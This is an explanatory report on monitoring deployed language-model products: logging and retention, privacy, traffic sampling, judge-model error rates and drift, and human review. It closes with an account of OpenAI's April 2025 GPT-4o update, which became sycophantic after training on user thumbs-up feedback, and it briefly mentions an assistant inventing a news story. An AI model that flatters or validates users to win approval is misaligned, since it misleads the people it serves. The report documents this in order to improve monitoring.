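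The standard record requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If an employee edits the policy without renaming the file, the identifier stays the same, so the company should also store a version number or hash for each document.

### Storage and personal data

A company can switch on full recording with a single setting, but the amount of text grows quickly. Every model call in a conversation normally includes everything that came before, so logging each call in full stores the early messages again and again. If each call adds m tokens, then after n calls the log of inputs contains

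m × (1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens,

of which only m × n are distinct. An agent that makes 20 calls and adds 500 tokens each time produces 10,000 tokens of text and 105,000 tokens of logs. The system prompt and tool descriptions, which also go out with every call, come on top of that.

OpenTelemetry lets companies record no content, put the content in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. According to OpenTelemetry, putting content in spans best suits cases such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or the storage complies with them. Long prompts may also exceed the size limits of monitoring systems. If recording software shortens them to fit, nobody can replay the exact request.

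For production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing conversations separately from traces, where they can have stricter access rules. The instructions were incomplete when published, with a note to "document a common approach" for references to the stored conversations. They also call for uploading conversations whether or not the system keeps the trace. A company that discards most of its traces to save money could therefore accumulate conversations with no record of which prompt or model produced them.

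Users put names, addresses, medical details and passwords into these conversations. Wang recommends deciding in advance which systems may record content, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

A company can redact its traces, meaning remove or mask sensitive details, before they leave its network. Honeycomb describes doing this in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that sits between the application and the monitoring vendor. Every span passes through the Collector, so the company can write its rules once. But masking at this stage is permanent. If a filter removed all dates to hide birthdays, it would also remove the delivery date from the refund trace, and nobody could then check whether the customer was within the refund period.

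Redacting after storage preserves the evidence for longer, but the company then holds an archive of unmasked conversations that somebody could steal or a court could demand. One compromise is to keep the original for a few days under tightly restricted access and a masked copy for longer. Investigators working from the masked copy should remember that a prompt containing a placeholder is a different input from one containing a name. For the same reason, the software should compute hashes before masking.

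Even if a company masks every name in its own traces, the provider still received the original prompt and may have logged it.

### Retention and the 2025 preservation order

OpenAI's policy, described in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), is to remove API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days and to delete a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement can use versions of the API that never log their prompts or answers.

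Thirty days is a short time to keep records that an investigation may need. When OpenAI responded to the complaints about laziness on 8 December 2023, it said it had last updated the model on 11 November. A customer who deleted conversations after 30 days would have had about three days left to save the last answers from before that update. Slow drift is even harder to investigate, because the answers needed for comparison may be six months old.

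A court can also override a retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered even temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

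OpenAI said the affected products were ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API when used without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. Zero-retention customers were also exempt, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed.

MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI and the news organisations ended their dispute over future deletions by agreeing to lift the general preservation duty from 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* dates the judge's order to 9 October. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts. On 22 October, OpenAI wrote that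 it was still holding some user data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access.

For a company that builds on somebody else's model, the episode means that a court can override a promise to delete data after 30 days, even in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the company. A zero-retention agreement avoids the problem on the provider's side, but it also leaves the provider with no copy of the conversation to examine when the customer complains that the model has changed. The customer's own traces are then the only record.

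### Full content or metadata only

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default but describes it as valuable for debugging. For example, Wu's assistant turned an error page into a report on a crisis at Hugging Face. The metadata for that request (the model's name, the token counts and the finish reason) could all have been normal, so someone had to read the text to find out that the crisis was invented.

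Storing the full text also lets a company check later for changes it didn't anticipate. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 began to capitalise its yes-or-no answers, no standard log field would have shown the difference. A company that had kept the old answers could have written a one-line check and run it over months of records. The original input is also needed to replay a request.

The case against recording full content is mostly about risk. Holloran suspects that most companies' tracing vendors have looser access controls than the companies' own databases, so a prompt copied into a trace may be less safe than the customer record it came from. Metadata alone is also enough to settle many questions, such as whether the model's name changed, answers are being cut off or the harness has started dropping messages. Wang considers full content useful evidence that is not always appropriate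 or necessary to keep. Monitoring vendors that charge for the data they handle benefit when customers record more of it.

The refund example suggests that a choice between logging only metadata and logging content as well is too coarse. A document identifier revealed the fault. It contains nothing about the customer, but OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default, along with the conversations. Prompt hashes, harness builds and flag settings are similarly harmless in most products. A company can keep all of these for every request for a year or more at little cost, and store the conversations separately for a few weeks.

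That still leaves nothing to read when someone asks how the product answered last spring. Fixed probes can partly fill this gap. The company writes the prompts itself, so they need not contain anyone's personal data, and it can keep every answer in full for as long as it likes.

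## 2023 to 2026: Sampling live traffic and scoring it automatically

Fixed probes cover only the questions somebody thought to write. To learn how a product handles everything else, a company has to look at live traffic. A busy product generates far more conversations than its staff can read, so people read a sample and software scores some or all of the rest. Either step can make an unchanged product look different or hide a real change.

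### Choosing which conversations to read

In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, say 1%. The failure rate in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the rate in all traffic, meaning it is right on average. But if 2% of conversations fail, reviewers read 49 good ones for every bad one, and uncommon kinds of request may hardly appear.

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or *strata*, such as languages or product features, and takes a chosen number of examples from each. A feature that accounts for 1% of traffic can then supply as many examples as the most popular one.

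A company can also decide whether to keep a trace after it ends, which engineers call *tail sampling*. The usual reasons to keep one are an error, a complaint or unusual length. Reviewers find many more failures per hour this way, but the failure rate among the traces they read is much higher than the rate across all the product's traffic.

To recover the overall rate, the company weights each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection:

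estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ y(i) / π(i), summed over the selected conversations

Here N is the total number of conversations, y(i) is 1 if conversation i failed and 0 if it didn't, and π(i) is the probability of selecting conversation i. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) traces the method to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 4,000 of them contain an error, a complaint or an unusually long exchange. The shop keeps 25% of those 4,000 and 1% of the rest.

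| Group | Conversations | Chance of selection | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, complaint or unusual length | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 / 0.25 = 1,200 |
| Everything else | 96,000 | 1% | 960 | 12 | 12 / 0.01 = 1,200 |

Failures make up 16% of what the reviewers read, but the weighted estimate is 2,400 in 100,000, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 1.7% to 3.1%, because half of it rests on only 12 conversations. A uniform sample of the same size would have been about as precise, but tail sampling gives the shop 312 failures to study instead of about 47.

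Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected. If the shop had kept only the suspicious traces, it would have missed the other 1,200 failures and could not have estimated how many there were. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) addresses a similar problem in offline tests for very rare errors. It concentrates the tests on failure-prone inputs but includes some from the ordinary distribution so that no single result gets an enormous weight. In production, keeping a small uniform sample alongside the suspicious traces has the same effect.

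Each trace's record should include its selection probability, because engineers may later change the sampling rule. If they start keeping every trace with an error instead of a quarter of them, the unweighted failure rate jumps even though the product hasn't changed. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent harnesses, provides an example of recording these probabilities. Its general sample contained 80 runs for each pairing of a model and a harness, normally 20 that had earned full credit and 60 that hadn't, and every record included the run's stratum and selection probability.

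### How many conversations, and from where

Say a company compares two equal samples, one from before a suspected change and one from after it. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The usual approximation for the size of each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power.

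Detecting a general rise in failures from 2% to 3% requires about 3,800 conversations in each sample, which is a lot to read but possible. Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to find this way. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic at first affected 0.8% of requests to one of its models. If a fault of that size caused half of the affected requests to fail, the overall failure rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.4% (0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 50%).

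| Comparison | Failure rates | Conversations per sample |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before and after a general decline | 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |
| All traffic, before and after a fault in 0.8% of requests | 2% and 2.4% | About 23,000 |
| The affected servers and all the others | 50% and 2% | About 10 |

The formula is unreliable for samples as small as those in the last row, and an exact test would need about 14 conversations from each side. Either way, a field that identifies the server group reduces the work more than a thousandfold. For faults like this one, recording the right fields and comparing groups by them, known as *slicing*, matters far more than how much traffic a company reads.

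Nobody knows in advance which group to check, and a company that checks 50 groups at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms. A stricter threshold for each group reduces that number. At 0.1% per group, the formula gives about 20 conversations per group instead of ten, so checking all 50 groups means reading about 1,000 conversations, compared with 46,000 for the two large samples.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a stream of assistant answers in which quality fell on one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild version of the fault, even when an expensive model scored 30% of the answers, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it on the same budget.

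Slicing fails if the relevant field is missing. A model provider's customer usually can't see which servers handled a request, so it would have to compare 23,000 conversations with another 23,000, or slice by a field it can see that happens to be related, such as region or prompt length.

### Signals that cost almost nothing

Software can compute some signals for every conversation: the length of the answer, whether it looks like a refusal, whether the user retried, how much the user edited a draft before sending it, and whether the user clicked thumbs-down. Because these signals cover all traffic, even small slices of it contain plenty of data. Length alone would have revealed the 2023 change in GPT-4's answers about prime numbers.

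All these signals are also affected by things other than quality. Users retry when a page is slow, and a redesigned page can double the clicks on a button. Refusals may explain less of users' dissatisfaction than one might expect. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M, and found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

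Users' next messages are more informative. In them, users rephrase the request, point out a mistake or ask for something the answer left out. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of these turns contained feedback, mostly negative. Praise was rare and sometimes a bad sign, since some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

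Detecting this feedback automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it picked out contained none. A detector this inaccurate can't measure how many users are unhappy, but it may still show a change. If it misses the same proportion of complaints every week, a doubling of complaints will roughly double the number it finds. A new model could change that proportion by making a different kind of mistake, which users complain about in different words.

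### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria, such as "Does the answer give the refund period stated in the retrieved policy?" The practice spread after a 2023 benchmark, MT-Bench, used GPT-4 as a judge. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers it passes.

Automatic judges tend to be weakest at catching bad output. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to write comments on 366 faulty student programs and then to judge one another's comments. People labelled the output of six of the models, which took an estimated 200 hours. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. At those rates, if the true failure rate doubled from 7.5% to 15%, the flag rate would rise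 only from about 5.6% to 7.2%. Adding judges helped a little. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid comments, and a rule that let any four of the 14 judges reject a comment caught 31%.

The newest of those judges date from the first half of 2025, and some later models are better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. It measured agreement with the reference labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.309.

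On MT-Bench, which asks which of two answers people prefer, even the best judge scored only 0.511 after correction for chance, although it matched people's choices 84.9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures for every judge, and attributed them to chance agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge and the people would have to agree by luck 69% of the time to produce its gap. The 84.9% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

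They also showed that a judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated their verdicts when asked again, but both favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt. A team that checked only whether its judge's scores were stable would have missed this bias. Rankings also varied by task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a good result on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will score refund conversations well.

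Asking the same judge model several times adds little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), five votes from one small model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether LLM judges recognise the faults that users point out. A model revised flawed answers twice, once with the user's correction and once without. When only the version written with the correction fixed the fault, a judge should prefer it. In real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34% of cases for one revising model and 54% for another. These figures are uncertain because a model also decided which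 versions had fixed the fault, and on real conversations it agreed poorly with human checkers (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where Gemini chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases. Those error rates are still a reason to keep users' complaints as a separate signal.

A company can also fail to act on a judge's observations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed test conversations with an ordering agent that their company had built for a Singapore coffee brand. People confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic quality gate failed none of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about the shopping cart or the order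 confirmation under brand voice. The scores did not affect the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

This is therefore evidence mainly about how the company had connected its judge, and less about what judges can detect. The notes may not have been very accurate either. Two people who independently labelled 80 of the agent's conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, while the judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations. The finding that probably applies most widely is that a judge needs to see the whole conversation and the state of the order. The gate missed faults that appear only when several turns are compared, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered.

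### Correcting for the judge's errors

A company that knows its judge's error rates can estimate the true failure rate. Flags come from real failures that the judge catches and from good answers that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

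true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of conversations, the true failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. In 1,000 conversations, 40 would be failures, and the judge would flag 32 of them, along with 48 of the 960 good conversations. So 60% of its flags are false alarms, even though it classifies about 94% of conversations correctly.

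The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, which are estimated from examples that people have labelled. If the 95% specificity comes from 200 good conversations, its plausible range is roughly 92% to 98%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to nearly 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling effort to narrow that interval. If the judge flags nothing, as in the coffee example, the formula returns zero or less however many failures there are.

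Judge errors also make changes harder to detect. With this judge, a rise in true failures from 2% to 3% raises the flag rate only from 6.5% to 7.25%. Detecting that rise takes about 18,000 judged conversations per sample instead of 3,800 accurately labelled ones, though the judged conversations may still cost less.

A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates may depend on the model that wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish right from wrong answers by Gemma 3 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09) but did better with Qwen 2.5 (0.38). Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that suspects its model has changed faces the same problem, because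 it measured the judge's error rates on the old model's answers. It needs fresh labels for the new answers before it corrects the judge's scores. Error rates can also differ between slices, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that estimates them separately for each stratum.

Kim's alternative is to keep human raters permanently. The judge scores every conversation, people rate a random subset, and the difference between their ratings and the judge's is used to correct the total. Because the company sets the selection probabilities, the estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor. How many human ratings this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. If R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores are as informative as 200 human ratings. However many conversations the judge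 scores, the same precision requires at least (1 − R²) times the original number of human ratings.

That limit is severe when failures are rare. The judge in the example above has an R² of about 0.29 when 4% of conversations fail, so it can reduce human reading by at most about 29% if people read conversations at random. Drawing about a third of the reviewed conversations from the 8% that the judge flags, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, raises the possible reduction to about 60%.

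### When the judge is what changed

If a company calls its judge model by a name that isn't tied to a fixed version, the provider can replace the judge overnight, and the flag rate can jump even though the product hasn't changed. The quickest check is to score last month's stored answers again. If they get lower marks than they did the first time, the judge has changed.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judge models are stricter by giving the same research proposals to old and new versions of several models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one. Gemma 4's average hardly differed from Gemma 3's on the larger set, but 39% of the proposals in the top-rated 30% were replaced by others, 35 percentage points more than random variation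 would explain. A dashboard that showed only averages would not have revealed this change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one.

Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge before use, with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If most scores fall on one value, the company shouldn't use the judge. If the ranking of the examples has changed by more than it would between repeat runs, the company should rescore the old answers with the new judge. If only the average score has changed, it can adjust the scale. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the audit then gave the right diagnosis for GPT-5.5.

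Li's method checks the judge continuously by having the current judge score one human-labelled example after every five live items. The examples and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels suggests that the judge has changed. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the product. The absence of misattributions was partly built in, because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responded only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a fairer test, and the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset.

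The number of labelled examples matters. In a simulated change, the method identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs when it had 50 examples instead of 200 and a quarter as many checks. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A running series of scores therefore needs the sequential methods that *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends.

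Most of the remaining precautions are the same as for the product itself. The company should request a dated snapshot of the judge and store the judge's name, a hash of its prompt and its raw output with every score. Yang and colleagues learned why raw output matters when they experimented with debating judges. When their software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. They hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of a large improvement came from the debate. When a snapshot nears retirement, the company can run the old and new judges on the same conversations for a few weeks and begin a new series of scores. A company that hosts an open model as its judge can keep the same weights for as long as it likes.

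*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for what happens when a fixed judge agrees less and less with people because users, company policies or the mix of cases have changed. For example, a judge set up for questions about refunds may do badly once customers start asking about subscriptions. A fixed set of labelled examples can't reveal this because it contains no questions about subscriptions. People therefore have to keep labelling recent conversations as well.

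## Human review and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People have to supply the labels that correct a judge model, and they have to notice a new kind of fault before anyone can write a criterion for it. Most companies with agents in production seem to use some human checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated a deployed agent, 74% had people check its output, 52% used judge models and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined judges with human checks.

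Pan and colleagues conclude that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, so the question can't show which method they relied on most. With 31 responses, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The figure also combines companies where experts grade answers with companies where an engineer approves each action that an agent proposes. The approval step stops individual mistakes, but the company will notice a change in behaviour only if somebody also tracks how often the engineers reject actions.

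### From a conversation to a test

The shop with the refund assistant could fill its review queue with a small uniform sample of traces plus some suspicious ones. Software would mask names, addresses and order numbers. Reviewers would see the retrieved documents and tool results as well as the conversation, because an answer that quotes last year's refund period looks fine to someone who can't see where it came from. The queue would hide the model's name so that a reviewer who has heard about a new model doesn't go looking for faults in it.

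In the first round, reviewers read conversations without a list of categories. A form with fixed categories can hide a fault, as the coffee-ordering agent's scoring form did. Instead, reviewers write a sentence about what went wrong in each bad conversation, then sort the sentences into types of failure. Social scientists call this *open coding*. Pan and colleagues used it on their own interviews. At least three researchers coded each set of notes independently, then discussed their differences.

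The reviewers then write a rubric with specific criteria, because two people will often disagree about whether an answer was "helpful" but can usually agree on whether it gave the refund period in the current policy. Each criterion needs examples of a pass and a fail, and at least one borderline case with the decision explained.

Two reviewers label the same conversations without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles any disagreements. In the shop, this should be whoever is responsible for the refund policy, because disagreements are often about what the shop wants, and a more experienced engineer may not know that any better than the reviewers do. Each decision goes into the rubric as a new borderline case.

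Finally, the shop turns each confirmed failure into a test. It keeps the request, replaces the customer's details with invented ones and writes down what a correct answer must contain. It runs the test several times on the version that failed, because a test that the faulty version always passes won't catch the fault if it returns. The finding can also become a criterion for the judge model or, if simple code can check it, a rule that runs on all live traffic. Pan and colleagues found teams in fields such as human resources and infrastructure building test sets in much this way, starting with a few approved answers and adding real interactions that experts had reviewed. But 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had no formal benchmark.

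### Reviewers change their criteria

A rubric is hard to settle in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who used a tool that writes automatic checks and keeps those that best match the user's own grades. They graded the named entities, such as people and companies, that a model had picked out from 100 tweets.

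Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad answer they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had at first required every item on the model's list to be a proper noun. After reading more answers, they wanted to pass any list in which most items were. Some participants changed earlier grades. To stay consistent with previous grades, one instead gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable.

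Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. The sessions lasted 75 minutes at most and the researchers supplied the task, so a team that has reviewed the same product for a year probably revises its criteria less. But a new model makes new kinds of mistakes, which would push reviewers to revise their criteria just when the company wants to compare the new model with the old one.

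Loosening a criterion can make a product look better even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose 30 lists in 100 contain at least one item that isn't a proper noun, but such items are the majority in only eight. Changing the criterion from "all items are proper nouns" to "most items are proper nouns" would cut the failure rate from 30% to 8%.

The precautions resemble those for a judge model that might change. The company can store the rubric's version with every label and mix some of last month's conversations, unmarked, into this month's queue. If reviewers fail more of those conversations than they did last month, their standards have changed.

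### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Raw agreement between reviewers is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two people label the same 100 conversations, and each marks ten as bad.

| | Second reviewer: bad | Second reviewer: good |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: bad | 6 | 4 |
| First reviewer: good | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92. But if each had picked ten conversations at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

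κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

In the table, the reviewers agreed on only six of the 14 conversations that at least one of them marked as bad. Each would report a failure rate of 10%, so a dashboard would show the same figure whichever reviewer it relied on, even though they were partly counting different conversations.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If each reviewer marked half the conversations as bad, 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Scores from a queue of suspicious traces are therefore not comparable with scores from a uniform sample. Even simple labelling can produce a middling score. Pan and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.636 for their own sorting of the surveyed agents into fields such as finance and technology, which seems easier than deciding whether an answer was misleading.

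### What 200 readings a day can find

Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are bad. Reviewers who read 200 at random each day will find one bad conversation every five days on average, and none on 82% of days. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate, they would need to read about 23,500 conversations from before the change and as many from after it. Each set would take them nearly four months.

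A filter, such as a judge model, can choose more promising conversations. If its precision is 5%, meaning that 5% of what it flags is really bad, 200 flagged conversations will contain ten bad ones. That is 50 times as many as a random sample would yield. But however long the reviewers keep reading flagged conversations, they will never learn what the filter misses. Two filters with the same precision can be very different:

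| Per day | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Bad conversations among them | 100 | 900 |
| Bad conversations missed | 900 | 100 |
| Bad conversations found in 200 readings | 10 | 10 |

The reviewers' work would look the same with either filter, so telling them apart requires someone to read conversations that the filter did not flag. Reading 200 a day for a month would turn up five or six bad ones with the narrow filter, and probably one or none with the broad filter. Every team that Pan and colleagues interviewed about judge models did something similar. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts received the low-confidence ones, and people also checked a random share of the rest.

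*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. Later that year, the company analysed a statistical sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, someone who checked 200 random users a day would find about one such user a week, while the total across ChatGPT's user base was 560,000 people.

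### Who may read the conversations

Reviewers can't do any of this unless they are allowed to see what users write. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. One aim was to make the chatbot less *sycophantic*, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree with users. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

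*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. According to OpenAI's description of its masking model, the model can miss uncommon identifiers and can mask too little when the text provides little context.

A person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats. European Union law also governs what companies tell users. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. On that reading, a company that sends conversations to outside reviewers must still inform users, even if it removes their names first.

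Anthropic told reporters that it also uses human review, for users who switch the setting on. Some review is for enforcement rather than measuring quality. When a user seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small trained team that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

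Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn from conversations without anyone reading them, and states that it gives employees no access to the raw text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Clio*. A model summarises some attribute of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and another check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the groups, with figures such as their size and the share of refusals.

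In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, and Anthropic has used it this way around launches. But grouping conversations by what users ask for mainly reveals changes in the inputs. To find a change in behaviour, an analyst has to group them by how the assistant responded, for example when the user was wrong.

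In August 2026, Anthropic, which had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, described a pilot in which three outside research groups used it to study Claude's traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that a poorly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because no one could read the original conversations. The groups first tried their questions on the public WildChat collection, where they could compare the results with the conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual and less creative than WildChat's.

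Clio does not formally guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues relied on several imperfect layers of protection, and found no private data in the final groups when they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held artificial medical conversations. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person could recover the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and listed further protections it was exploring. An outside audit of the 2026 pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider an attacker with these abilities.

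### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's measurements but had worried some of its testers. OpenAI had been updating the model since May 2024, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the process. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals included whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

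The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

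Engineers had made many candidate versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the few that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests with some of ChatGPT's users, and one that employees called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The offline evaluations also generally looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, discouraged it.

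Experienced staff also spent time talking to each new model, which the company called a "vibe check". Some said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

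OpenAI had its reputation to protect when it wrote its account, and the employees spoke months later, after the problem was widely known. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but nobody recorded it as a finding in the launch review. Either way, OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' impressions and launched the update.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
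|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous update, known internally as GG |
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout of HH begins |
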